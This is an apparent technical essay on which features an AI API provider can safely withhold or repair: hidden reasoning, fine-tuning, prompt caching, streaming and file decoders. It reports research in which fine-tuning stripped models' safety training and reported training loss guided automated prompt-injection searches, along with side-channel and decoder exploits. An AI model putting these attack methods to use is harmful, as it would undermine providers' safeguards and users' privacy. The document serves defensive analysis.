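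Between September and November, anyone with an older account could continue as before on the newest models. This spared established customers a sudden failure, but it left another route open to distillers who already had older accounts or could buy them. Customers can also still edit the conversation history if they remove the thinking blocks first. Anthropic has withheld the combination of altered history and old reasoning, much as OpenAI withheld the combination of logit bias and log-probabilities in 2024.

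Anthropic has also tied thinking blocks to accounts on Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. If another, unlinked account sends one of these blocks, the service answers without it. This protects private information in a leaked conversation and stops a banned distiller from continuing with the same material on another account. Legitimate customers lose little, because accounts within one organisation are usually linked automatically.

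### Why distillers want the reasoning

Distillation works better when the training text contains more of the steps leading to an answer. Suppose a model solves a long probability problem and outputs only "7/24". A smaller model trained on that output has to infer how to get from the question to the number. If the training text includes 400 tokens of working, the smaller model can learn to predict each step from the ones before it.

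Two experiments from 2025 suggest how much a model can gain from training on another model's outputs. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples from its larger reasoning model, R1, and the smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. The same base model reached only 47.0% when DeepSeek instead used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues trained another 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 problems, with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models, and raised its score on the same competition from 8 problems out of 30 to 15. Neither experiment separates the effect of the reasoning from the effect of the answers that came with it.

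AI laboratories have reported distillation by competitors on a much larger scale. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. These figures come from the companies themselves, which have a commercial interest in the matter.

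If Anthropic's figures are right, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so a limit per account would have done little. A distiller who wanted only a thousand good examples, as in *s1*, might not stand out from an ordinary customer. Withholding the reasoning is more promising in principle, because it also affects distillers who send few requests. But they can still train on Claude's final answers, which often include an explanation, and Anthropic gives no figures for how much the new check raises their costs.

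### What hidden reasoning costs customers

Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to customers, while Claude 4 models returned a summary and encrypted the rest. AWS's *Extended thinking* adds that a separate model writes these summaries, and that customers who wanted Claude 4's full reasoning had to ask their account team. Anthropic stated that Fable 5, released in June 2026, never returns its raw reasoning. The service also omits the summary unless the customer asks for it.

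Asking Claude to repeat its reasoning may not work either. Fable 5 introduced a refusal category for requests that breach Anthropic's rules on copying its models. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* warns that the model may decline when pressed to reproduce its internal reasoning in an answer.

Customers have reason to object. A developer whose program gives a wrong answer may need to know whether the model misread the question or made a mistake later on, and a summary can omit the step that went wrong. Anthropic also charges for reasoning tokens even when it doesn't return their text. It has reported the number of these tokens since May 2026, but customers can't count them independently.

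A model's visible reasoning was never a reliable way to check its answers. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, Chen and colleagues gave models hints that affected their answers, then checked whether the reasoning mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints only about a quarter of the time. Whether or not the reasoning is visible, a lawyer checking a contract summary is better off asking for quotations from the contract, and a programmer can test the code. Hiding the reasoning is a more serious loss for people who study how models reason, but a provider could give them access under an agreement without publishing the text to everyone.

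### Fine-tuning endpoints

Fine-tuning gives customers more control than any of the settings above, because it changes the model itself. The customer uploads a file of example questions with the answers they want. The provider adjusts the weights, or trains a small adapter, to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer uploads tasks and a way of scoring the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The customer can usually also choose settings such as the number of passes through the examples.

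The provider normally keeps the new model's weights. It gives the customer a name that identifies the model in requests and a record of how training went. The provider therefore runs, on its own computers, a model whose last stage of training the customer designed. Even thorough safety tests of the original model don't show how this version behaves.

Using OpenAI's early fine-tuning services, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) and Pelrine and colleagues (2023) found that a small, inexpensive amount of fine-tuning could remove much of the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, respectively. Qi, Zeng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken safety training to a lesser degree, so a customer may do this by accident.

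Providers can screen the uploaded examples, but Davies and colleagues (2025) showed that checking each example separately can miss an attack in which every example is harmless by itself. Providers can also look for patterns across the whole file or test the finished model before letting anyone use it. Testing also catches accidental damage, which a search for harmful examples would overlook, but it can't cover everything the customer might later ask.

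The training record can help an attacker too. Its main figure is the loss, which measures how unlikely the model considers the desired answers. For an answer of n tokens,

loss = −(1/n) Σ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the probability that the model gave to token t. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is about 0.77. A reader can work backwards from 0.77 to a probability of 10% for the whole answer. A provider that withholds log-probabilities but reports a precise loss for a few examples at a time has thus left a substitute route open.

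Labunets and colleagues (2025) used the loss reported by Google's fine-tuning service to guide an automated search for prompt injections. These attacks succeeded between 65% and 82% of the time against Gemini models. They describe this as a trade-off between usefulness and security. Developers need the loss to see whether training is working and when to stop. Reporting a rounded average over many examples would probably meet most developers' needs and give attackers much less information, but an attacker might recover some of the lost precision by running more training jobs.

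### Who could fine-tune which models

Providers have differed a good deal in the fine-tuning they offer. During 2025, OpenAI offered ordinary fine-tuning on its GPT-4.1 models and, from May, reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini for organisations that had verified their identity. Anthropic's offer was much narrower. From 2024, customers could fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic retired that model from its own service in April 2026.

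Google withdrew fine-tuning from the Gemini API, its simpler service for developers, in May 2025. Although this came only months after Labunets and colleagues' work, Google said the reason was that it was retiring the last model there that supported fine-tuning, and that it hoped to bring the feature back. Customers could still fine-tune Gemini models through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses.

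### Comparing prefill with fine-tuning

The four premises for safely withholding a feature give different results for prefill and fine-tuning, mostly because legitimate users would lose different things. The provider can easily withhold either one by rejecting requests that use prefill or refusing to start training jobs.

Most developers who used prefill can get a similar result another way, and some will get a better one. The gain in security is hard to estimate, because older Claude models still accept prefill and Anthropic hasn't published a comparison of attacks with and without it. But since so few customers lose anything important, even a modest gain may justify removing prefill.

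The usual replacement for fine-tuning is to put examples in the prompt. Newer models make this easier by accepting up to a million tokens, but the cost can be prohibitive. If a company has 2,000 examples of 300 tokens each, sending all 600,000 tokens to Opus 5.5 costs $2.40 per request at the normal price of $4 per million. If the provider can reuse a stored copy of the examples, at $0.20 per million, the cost falls to 12 cents, but 100,000 requests still cost $12,000. With fine-tuning, the company could train on the examples once and then send only the new question. A company that needs a small, fast model for an unusual task or a poorly supported language may find that no prompt works well enough.

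Such a company could fine-tune an open-weight model if it has the staff and hardware. Attackers can do the same, with no provider screening their training examples. Withholding fine-tuning on a closed model therefore denies attackers only what that model can do beyond the best open-weight ones. That may be very little for a provider's older and smaller models, but it could be a great deal for its most capable model.

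A provider could reasonably let the public fine-tune its weaker models, with tests of each finished model, and let only verified organisations fine-tune its strongest ones. Tiered access to prefill would hardly be worth the trouble, except perhaps for researchers who need prefill to test the model.

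## Caching and streaming: repairing a feature instead of removing it

Prefill and fine-tuning give customers more control over a model, whereas prompt caching and streaming only make it respond faster. But caching and streaming can both create a side channel, which leaks information through timing, message size or another by-product of how a service runs. Caching can leak information to another customer, while streaming can leak it to someone who can watch the victim's internet connection and may not have an account.

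### How a shared cache exposes prompts

Before a model writes anything, it has to compute a set of intermediate values for each token in the prompt. In most language models, these values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same 5,000 tokens, the service can store the values for those tokens from the first prompt and reuse them for the second. A lawyer who sends a long contract followed by a question, and then the same contract followed by a new question, will see the second answer start sooner.

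The leak arises when a provider uses one cache for all its customers. Suppose an outsider guesses how a confidential letter begins and sends that opening to the model. An unusually fast reply suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether commercial services leaked in this way. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else could plausibly have sent. A second account then sent a prompt that matched the first 95% of it, and the researchers timed the reply. They compared 250 such timings with 250 for entirely new prompts, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic is

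D = max over t of [F₁(t) − F₂(t)],

where F₁(t) is the share of replies to matching prompts that started within t seconds, and F₂(t) is the same share for new prompts. If 70% of the first group but only 20% of the second started within half a second, D would be at least 0.5. Without caching, the two groups should differ only by chance. The researchers required a result with less than a 1 in 100 million probability of arising by chance, which for samples of this size means a D of roughly 0.3.

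Gu and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024. They detected caching at eight and sharing between unrelated customers at seven, including OpenAI, Microsoft Azure and Perplexity. OpenAI shared its cache this widely only for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. For the chat models they tested, OpenAI and Anthropic shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies documented. After the researchers reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or documenting their policy. OpenAI closed the leak in its embedding model.

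DeepSeek's service also cached prompts, but the researchers found no measurable difference in its response times. The service's output included a count of how many of the customer's tokens came from the cache. This was harmless because DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate. If users had shared a cache, an attacker could have used that count to learn whether someone else had sent a particular prompt, without measuring response times.

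The researchers could not extract anyone's prompt token by token. A single wrong token ends the match, and they couldn't reliably detect when a guess matched one more token. Sending a guess also puts it in the cache, so a second measurement may detect only the attacker's own first attempt. An attacker could more realistically confirm a guess about a long document or fill in a blank in a known template.

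### What separate caches cost

The simplest repair is to give each customer a separate cache. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, tested this repair against three published attacks, allowing up to 10,000 guesses per target. They used three open models with between 1.8 and 14 billion parameters, running on a server they controlled. With a shared cache, the attacks succeeded between 59% and 92% of the time on the largest model. With separate caches, none succeeded more than 1% of the time on any model. The test conditions favoured the attacker, who could, for example, clear the cache between measurements, so the shared-cache figures probably overstate the danger to customers of a busy commercial service.

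Researchers disagree about how much separate caches reduce performance. Gu and colleagues expect them to keep most of the benefit of caching, since different people seldom send prompts with long identical openings. But in Yan and Zhang's tests on the largest model, the first token took 44% to 46% longer to arrive with separate caches. On another model, a server with a shared cache handled about 1.6 times as many requests as one with separate caches. Yan and Zhang were promoting a rival defence, but their result is plausible where many customers use the same long template.

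The disagreement matters less if a provider separates caches by organisation. A company whose chatbot begins every conversation with the same 3,000-token system prompt can still reuse the cached prompt for all its users, because the requests come from one account, and it keeps any discount for repeated text. But those users share a cache with one another, so a company that handles medical questions might want to divide the cache further.

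Several proposals from 2026 try to recover the remaining savings:

- *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) proposes tying each cache entry to the authenticated customer, and claims that a refinement of this method still allows customers to reuse common text.
- *CacheSolidarity* (2026) isolates entries selectively. It leaves one case open, and closing it would require flagging every entry, which amounts to a separate cache for each user.
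- Yan and Zhang keep the shared cache but delay replies when someone tries many different continuations of a sensitive prompt. Attacks then succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, and an ordinary first request was no slower.

The last proposal does not slow the first guess, so it works better against a long search than against someone who wants to confirm one suspicion.

Some services use a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer to any sufficiently similar question. This leaks more information, because a match saves the time of writing the whole answer. In a simulation with ten possible medical topics, Yan and Zhang could identify another user's topic at least 96% of the time.

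### How streaming reveals an answer

Most chat services stream their answers, sending each piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the text but not its length, since the encrypted message is as long as the original plus a fixed amount. If a service sends one token at a time, an observer can work out how many characters each token has. The observer could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi. "Take two tablets daily" might appear as 4, 4, 8 and 6, counting the spaces. Many other phrases fit this pattern, but an observer who knows the subject or the model's usual style can rule out most of them.

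Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to guess text from these lengths. Across 10,000 GPT-4 answers, it reconstructed 29% of first sentences very closely and identified the topic of 55%. (*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives 27% and 53% for the same attack.) First sentences are the easiest part because assistants tend to open with stock phrases. For whole answers, the model identified the topic 38% of the time.

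Many services were vulnerable to this attack at the time, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude. Cloudflare, which hosts AI models, responded by adding text of random length to each message. OpenAI's API already sent tokens in pairs, and the attack identified the topic of only 18% of first sentences there.

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether the overall pattern of a stream could reveal a conversation's topic even when individual tokens could not be measured. The two Microsoft researchers sent each of 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each question 100 times, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the size and timing of the encrypted messages and tested them on wordings held back from training.

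They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. A score of 100% means the classifier finds every money-laundering question without a false alarm, and guessing scores about 50%. The best classifier scored above 98% for 12 models and above 97% for 17. The most resistant models were Amazon's two Nova models and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE-mini, with scores between 71% and 78%.

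The researchers also projected that, for 17 models, an observer could find a fifth of the conversations about the topic with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were about it. The test was too small to establish this. Even if all 11,716 unrelated questions had been in the test set, a single false alarm among them would have reduced the projected precision from 100% to about 19%. The study also covered only one topic, so it is stronger evidence that the leak exists than of how well mass surveillance would work.

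### Whether the streaming repairs hold

OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft's Azure service in October. Other providers declined or never replied. According to Microsoft's announcement of the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), OpenAI and Azure add a field of random text to each streamed message, and Mistral does something similar.

Microsoft considers that the padding on Azure leaves no practical risk, although it only lowered the classifier's score for GPT-4o mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. Both can be true because a small fall in the score can make a large difference when the topic is rare. With a score of 93.4% in the main experiment, an observer could find a fifth of the target conversations only by accepting that nearly 99% of the alarms were false. But if an observer already suspects someone, the chance that this person's conversation is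 on the target topic is much higher than one in 10,000, and padding protects them less.

*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a language model and considered only one fully defended, the chatbots that large companies such as OpenAI and Google run themselves. A smaller company may receive a padded stream from its provider, remove the padding and send the text on to its users one token at a time, so an observer near the user sees the unprotected stream. On a chatbot of this kind, built on a GPT model, the researchers correctly identified 92% of the time which of ten medical topics a conversation was about. The company running the chatbot has to repair the connection to its users itself, but popular software for building chatbots doesn't support padding.

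Padding also does not hide when tokens arrive. Many services generate text faster with speculative decoding, in which a faster method proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. Tokens that pass arrive in a burst, and the pattern of bursts depends on the text. Schneier (2026), in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, quotes a study in which an observer could identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent with over 75% accuracy for each of four speculative decoding methods. With more random output, accuracy for one method fell to 24%, still well above the 2% expected from guessing. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) concludes that a defence has to reshape the whole pattern of traffic, because masking one feature leaves the others exposed.

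### Repair compared with removal

The table uses Yan and Zhang's measurements for caching and McDonald and Bar Or's for streaming. The streaming percentages are classifier scores, where guessing would score about 50%.

| Feature | Measure | Remaining leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caching | Remove it | None through the cache | Slower replies and no discount for repeated text |
| Caching | Separate caches | Attacks succeed at most 1% of the time | First token up to 46% later on the largest model, at moderate load |
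| Caching | Delay every reply to a sensitive prompt | Attacks succeed about 0% of the time | First token after 417 milliseconds instead of 149 |
| Streaming | Remove it | Total length and total time | Users wait for the whole answer |
| Streaming | Pad each message | Score falls from 97.5% to 92.9% | More bandwidth |
| Streaming | Send five tokens at a time | Score falls from 98.2% to 94.8% on a model that resisted the repairs, and further on most others | Text appears in small bursts |
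| Streaming | Add dummy messages | Score falls from 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

If the operator can isolate and repair the leak in a valuable feature, withholding the feature fails the test that attackers should lose more than legitimate users do. Users would lose the whole feature, while attackers would lose only what the repair had left them. Caching is the clearest example, because giving each customer a separate cache stops nearly all the measured attacks on other customers and still lets customers reuse their own prompts.

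Separating customers' caches does not prevent every leak. Gu and colleagues worked out a previously unpublished fact about the design of OpenAI's embedding model from how its cache behaved, which an attacker can observe from a single account. A provider that wants to hide such facts would have to disable caching or delay the fast replies. With a delay, caching still saves the provider computation, but customers no longer get faster answers.

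The case for repairing streaming is weaker, because every repair still leaks substantial information. But removing streaming makes users wait longer and doesn't stop the leak completely. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, a 400-token answer sent whole takes eight seconds to arrive, while sending five tokens at a time delays the first words by less than a tenth of a second. Even without streaming, an observer can see the answer's length and how long it took, and McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier work in which total response time revealed the language a model was translating into.

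Providers can also safely let users control streaming, since the user is at risk and not the operator. A provider could pad and batch every stream by default and let a journalist or a patient choose to receive whole answers. Microsoft already advises people worried about surveillance to avoid streaming, or to use a virtual private network (VPN) for extra protection.

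## File formats and the software that decodes them

A service that accepts a file format has to run a decoder on whatever bytes the sender put in the file. An image file contains numbers that describe the picture, such as its width and height, and the decoder uses them to reserve memory and decide where each pixel goes. Suppose the decoder reserves room for 1,000 pixels, but a later number in the file makes it write 2,000. The extra data overwrites whatever came next in memory, and an attacker can sometimes get the server to run the extra data as code. Most of the popular decoders are written in C or C++, which are fast but don't check for this mistake automatically.

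Such an attack can succeed before the model has received anything, so the model's safety training offers no protection.

### Formats a library reads and formats a service needs

Operators rarely write their own decoders. They use a general library, and its developers include as many formats as they can because they don't know which ones each user will need. Pillow's *Image file formats*, the documentation of a popular Python library for images, has 24 headings for formats that Pillow can read and write and 20 for formats that it can only read. On an ordinary Linux server, 39 of these 44 would work by default. Of the other five, two need an extra package, two need a separate function, and one needs Windows.

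Anthropic's *Vision*, the guide to sending images to Claude, lists four formats: JPEG, PNG, GIF and WebP. Google Cloud's *Supported image formats and dimensions* lists nine for Google's image-analysis service, adding BMP, TIFF, PDF, icons and raw camera files.

A service that offered Anthropic's four formats but passed every upload to Pillow would expose decoders for 35 other formats. These include World of Warcraft textures, fax documents, astronomical data and pictures from the first two versions of Windows. Some of these decoders are short and probably add little risk. EPS is more worrying because an EPS file can contain a PostScript program, which Pillow runs if the server has the Ghostscript interpreter.

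Operators can reduce the number of formats a library decodes without replacing the library. Pillow's function for opening images accepts a list of formats to try and ignores the rest. FFmpeg, a widely used audio and video library, has several hundred decoders in its standard build, but an operator can compile a version with only the few the service needs.

### Checking what a file contains

An allowlist of formats has to check each file's contents, because the sender chooses the file's name. Pillow identifies a file's format from its contents and ignores the name. If a service checked only that names ended in ".png", it would accept a TIFF file called cat.png, and Pillow would run its TIFF decoder.

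Most image formats begin with a fixed signature. Every PNG file starts with the same eight bytes, for example, and every GIF starts with the letters GIF. The service can read the signature, refuse anything not on the list and pass the rest to the one decoder that matches. It shouldn't let a general library identify the file a second time, since the library might identify it as a different format.

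A file's signature identifies only its outer format. Pillow can write TIFF files with any of 14 compression methods, including JPEG and WebP, so a service that refuses WebP files but accepts TIFF may still run a WebP decoder. Video files are also containers, so an allowlist for video should name the permitted codecs (the methods of compressing the pictures and sound).

Permitted files can also become far larger when decoded. By default, vLLM rejects images of more than about 179 million pixels and audio that decodes to more than ten minutes. A false header can defeat the duration limit. A clip of 160 million samples at 16,000 samples a second lasts nearly three hours, but if the header gives the rate as 384,000, it appears to last under seven minutes. vLLM therefore also limits decoded audio to 256 MiB of memory, less than half of what this clip would need.

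### Popular, simple and well tested

People often defend a format as well known, which can mean that it is widely used, that its structure is simple enough to decode without mistakes, or that testers have spent years looking for flaws in its decoders. The ratings below are judgements, not measurements.

| Format | Widely used | Simple to parse | Well tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | Yes | Fairly: labelled blocks and one compression method | Yes |
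| JPEG | Yes | Partly: the basic version is manageable, but there are many variants | Yes for common variants |
| WebP | Yes, mainly on websites | No: two unrelated compression methods, one taken from video | Yes, but testers missed a serious flaw |
| SVG | Yes, for logos and diagrams | No: text that can contain scripts and links to other files | Mostly in browsers |
| TIFF | In scanning, publishing and science | No: many compression methods and optional fields | Unevenly |
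| PDF | Yes | No: can contain fonts, images, scripts and attached files | Common features only |
| Video | Yes | No: several containers and a great many codecs | Common codecs only |

Even a popular and heavily tested format such as WebP can be dangerous. In September 2023, Apple and Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported a flaw in libwebp, Google's library for the format. Some WebP files contain tables that the decoder needs to decompress the pixels. libwebp reserved a fixed amount of memory for these tables, and a malicious file could make it write past the end of that memory. Google fixed Chrome within a week and confirmed that attackers were already using the flaw.

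Chrome, Firefox and many other programs included libwebp, so one bug in it exposed all of them. Pillow's standard packages also included the vulnerable version until Pillow 10.0.1 updated it, so an AI service that read images with Pillow may have run the same code.

Google had fuzzed libwebp for years, feeding it huge numbers of altered files to see whether any made it crash. Ben Hawkes, a former leader of Google's Project Zero security team, argued that fuzzing was unlikely to find this flaw because it required a very particular combination of tables. Fuzzing is good at finding mistakes that many different files trigger, but some mistakes in a complicated format depend on several unusual conditions at once. Years of fuzzing are therefore weaker reassurance for WebP than for PNG.

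### Recognising the whole input first

*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (Sassaman, Patterson, Bratus and Shubina, 2011) offers a general explanation for flaws like this. Its approach, language-theoretic security, treats the valid inputs to a program as a language with a grammar. A program acts on its input, so a crafted input works rather like instructions for that program. The defender's best protection is to confirm that the whole input is valid before any other code uses it.

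Some input languages are harder to check than others. A program can check a date in a fixed format with very little memory. Nested brackets take more, because the program has to keep track of which ones are still open. The hardest inputs to check are themselves programs in a full programming language, such as PostScript. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, so no checker can reliably predict what such an input will do. Designers should therefore choose the simplest input language that serves their purpose.

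A full check of a PNG image confirms the signature, the length and checksum of each block, and the total size of the decompressed data. For an image 100 pixels wide and 50 high, with three bytes of colour per pixel, that total must be 50 × (1 + 300) = 15,050 bytes, because each row in the usual layout starts with one extra byte. If the data expands to 15,051 bytes, the checker rejects the file before anything copies a pixel.

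The libwebp flaw fits the theory well, because the old code filled in the tables while still working out whether they were valid. The repaired code checks them first and reserves more memory if a valid file needs it.

However, the checker also has to handle hostile bytes, and for PNG it has to decompress them, so a flaw in the checker would be just as exposed. A valid file can also still mislead the model. Checking a whole file first takes time, and it isn't possible for live video, which is still arriving. Strict checks will reject some damaged files that people want to use. Pillow refuses incomplete JPEG and PNG files by default but has a setting to allow them, presumably because some users need it.

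An AI operator can't redesign PNG or JPEG, but it can accept only some of each format's features. For example, a service that describes photographs could refuse animations and rare compression methods. Anthropic supports only still images and uses the first frame of any animation. This is more convenient for users than refusing the file, but the decoder still has to read part of it.

### Two flaws in vLLM

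In 2025 and 2026, vLLM had serious flaws in how it handled customer inputs, one in a feature that few customers need and the other in video decoding. The table gives severity scores out of 10. The scores for 2025 and for video use an older version of the scoring system, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

| Input | Affected versions and setting | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
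| Prompt embeddings, 2025 | 0.10.2 to before 0.11.1, anyone with access to the API | 8.8, high | Off by default from 0.11.1, missing check added in 0.13.0 |
| Prompt embeddings, crash on some models | 0.12.0 to before 0.24.0 | 7.1, high | 0.24.0 |
| Prompt embeddings, check bypassed | 0.20.2 (pre-release) to before 0.26.0, feature on | 6.3, medium | 0.26.0 |
| Video, 2026 | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1, servers with a video model | 9.8, critical | 0.14.1 |

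A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding. vLLM lets customers send embeddings instead of text, which is useful to some researchers but not to someone typing questions into a chatbot. Customers can send them in a compact form that lists only the non-zero values and their positions. OSV's *GHSA-mrw7-hf4f-83pf* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source software flaws, explains that vLLM didn't check those positions. A false position could make vLLM write outside the memory reserved for the data, which would crash the server and might let the attacker run code.

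The first fix only turned the feature off by default. Seven weeks later, OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) reported that servers with the feature on could still crash, and version 0.13.0 added the missing check. NixOS's *vLLM*, an entry in a Linux distribution's security tracker, describes how several embeddings sent at once could later get past that check. OSV's *CVE-2026-55514* covers the separate crash affecting certain models.

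Operators who left the feature off from version 0.11.1 onwards should have avoided all the later problems, while those who needed it had to install three more updates. Withholding the feature worked better than repairing it because few people use it and new faults kept appearing in its code. The developers now advise operators to enable it only for trusted users. vLLM also limits embeddings to 2 GiB once expanded, since a request of a few hundred bytes could otherwise take up hundreds of gigabytes.

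vLLM also accepted embeddings that stood for images. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62372* (2025) records that customers could crash a server by sending them in the wrong shape, even if its model wasn't meant to support them. As OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2019* (2026) points out, operators could block these embeddings by banning every input except text, but that defeats the purpose of a model that reads images. A separate switch would have let them withhold the embeddings and keep ordinary pictures.

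The video flaw combined two mistakes. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned Pillow's error message to the customer, and the message contained a memory address. Servers place data at random addresses to make attacks harder. The message cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about 8, according to *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The attacker could then exploit a flaw in a decoder for JPEG 2000, an uncommon image format, by sending a link to a malicious video.

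GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) notes that an API key didn't prevent the attack because it didn't protect the /invocations endpoint. Servers without a video model were safe. Leaving JPEG 2000 off a list of permitted image formats would not have protected an operator whose customers could send videos, because the video software had its own JPEG 2000 decoder. Replacing the detailed error with a plain "invalid image" would have made the attack much harder and inconvenienced customers very little.

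vLLM's allowlist of domains for linked files has had a gap too. NixOS reports that the software for one family of models fetched images and audio by its own route and ignored the list until version 0.26.0. Operators therefore need to test a restriction with each model they serve.

### Uploaded model files

Some services let customers upload whole models, which can be more dangerous than pictures because certain model formats can run code by design. Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores instructions for rebuilding the object. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) explain in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* that one of these instructions calls a function named in the file. This normally rebuilds part of a model, but a malicious file can name a function that runs commands on the server, even if the loading software has no bugs.

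Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, contains no instructions. A header gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the numbers follow. The loader can check these details before using the data. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of two-byte numbers must take up exactly 33,554,432 bytes. But safetensors can't store the model's design, so the loading software has to get it from elsewhere. If the design comes as Python code in the same download, running that code brings back the original risk.

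Casey and colleagues compared eight formats and marked only safetensors as safe. That rating seems harsh for ONNX, a format for moving models between tools. Their attack hid code in an ONNX file's metadata, but it relied on the victim to load that metadata or run a script that the attacker supplied, and running an attacker's script is dangerous whatever format the model uses.

As a compromise, PyTorch can load pickle files in a restricted mode that rebuilds only approved kinds of object, and this mode became the default in 2025. It doesn't guarantee safety, since vLLM was already using it to load prompt embeddings when researchers found the flaw described above. The restriction was meant to stop code in the file from running, but it didn't check that the numbers were well formed.

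The model files a hosting platform can refuse depend on what it does with them. Hugging Face, the largest public collection, accepts pickle files, scans them and flags those that may be unsafe. The warning helps people who download models, but they can ignore it. Amazon's Bedrock service runs imported models on Amazon's own machines. Amazon asks for weights in safetensors format and supports a limited set of model designs, so customers with an unsupported design have to use another service.

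Other platforms exist to run customers' code, so restricting the file format wouldn't protect them. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, the security company Praetorian describes testing an unnamed platform on which anyone could open a trial account. Praetorian's testers deployed a model that ran their own code, which let them reach the platform's internal services and databases. The platform needed to isolate customers' models from its internal network, whatever their format.

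### Evidence from Apple's Lockdown Mode

Apple introduced Lockdown Mode in 2022 for people at risk from expensive, targeted spyware. It blocks most types of message attachment other than certain images, video and audio, and turns off some complex web features, among other restrictions.

The libwebp flaw became public around the same time as an attack on iPhones that Citizen Lab called BLASTPASS. The attackers sent malicious images in attachments that normally hold tickets and boarding passes, and could install spyware without the victim touching anything. The attack worked on phones with the latest software, even though Apple already processed incoming messages in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with few permissions. Citizen Lab believed Lockdown Mode blocked the attack, and said Apple's security engineers had confirmed this.

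This is good evidence that refusing a complex input can stop a real attack that updates and a sandbox did not. However, it is only one attack, and Apple confirmed that Lockdown Mode would block it, not that it had protected a particular person. Earlier in 2023, Citizen Lab reported that some people using Lockdown Mode had seen warnings when attackers tried a different method, and found no sign that those attempts had succeeded. That attack began with Apple's home-automation software, so it is weaker evidence about file formats.

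Nobody has published a comparison of how often attacks succeed with Lockdown Mode on and off. Successful attacks may go unnoticed, and Citizen Lab thought the attackers might have learned to avoid triggering the warnings. The mode also turns off many features at once, so it is difficult to attribute any benefit to the attachment rules alone.

### Refusing, sandboxing or rewriting

Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, has a guideline called the Rule of 2. Code may handle untrusted input, use a language that allows memory errors, or run with high privileges, but it should never do all three. If a decoder does all three, an operator can refuse the format, rewrite the decoder in a safer language, or move it into a sandbox.

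A sandboxed decoder runs as a separate program with no network connection and no access to the model's weights. It receives one file and returns plain pixels. For a colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the main program rejects any output that isn't exactly three million bytes. An attacker who takes over the decoder can return false pixels, but needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox. The sandbox should start afresh for each file, or an attacker might see the next customer's pictures. Video is harder to isolate, because fast decoding often uses the same graphics processor as the model.

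Languages such as Rust and Go prevent nearly all writes outside reserved memory, so a decoder written in one of them would probably have turned the libwebp flaw into a harmless error. These languages don't stop a small file from expanding to fill the memory. Good PNG and JPEG decoders exist in these languages, but replacing everything in FFmpeg would be an enormous job.

Refusing a file format leads some users to convert their files elsewhere or leave, which is a common objection to doing it. How much this matters depends on the format. Refusing World of Warcraft textures would affect hardly anyone. But iPhones save photographs as HEIC by default, and many people don't know what that is. A service that simply refused HEIC would lose some of them, and others might upload private pictures to an unknown conversion website.

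The operator's app can avoid this by converting the photograph on the user's phone before sending it. An attacker can bypass the app, but the server will still accept only JPEG or PNG. Businesses that connect their own software to the service have to convert files themselves, which could be very expensive for an archive with millions of TIFF scans.

Operators can find out how much a restriction would affect each customer by recording the signatures of uploaded files for a month, without decoding any extra formats. If one customer, such as an archive, sends nearly all the TIFF files, the operator could give that customer a sandboxed TIFF decoder and refuse the format from everyone else.

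## Inputs that the model and people read differently

A model and a person can see different pictures in the same file, even when the file is valid and its decoder has no bugs. Software may shrink a picture, ignore one of its layers or show only one of its frames, and the software that prepares files for the model may make different choices from the software that displays them on a screen.

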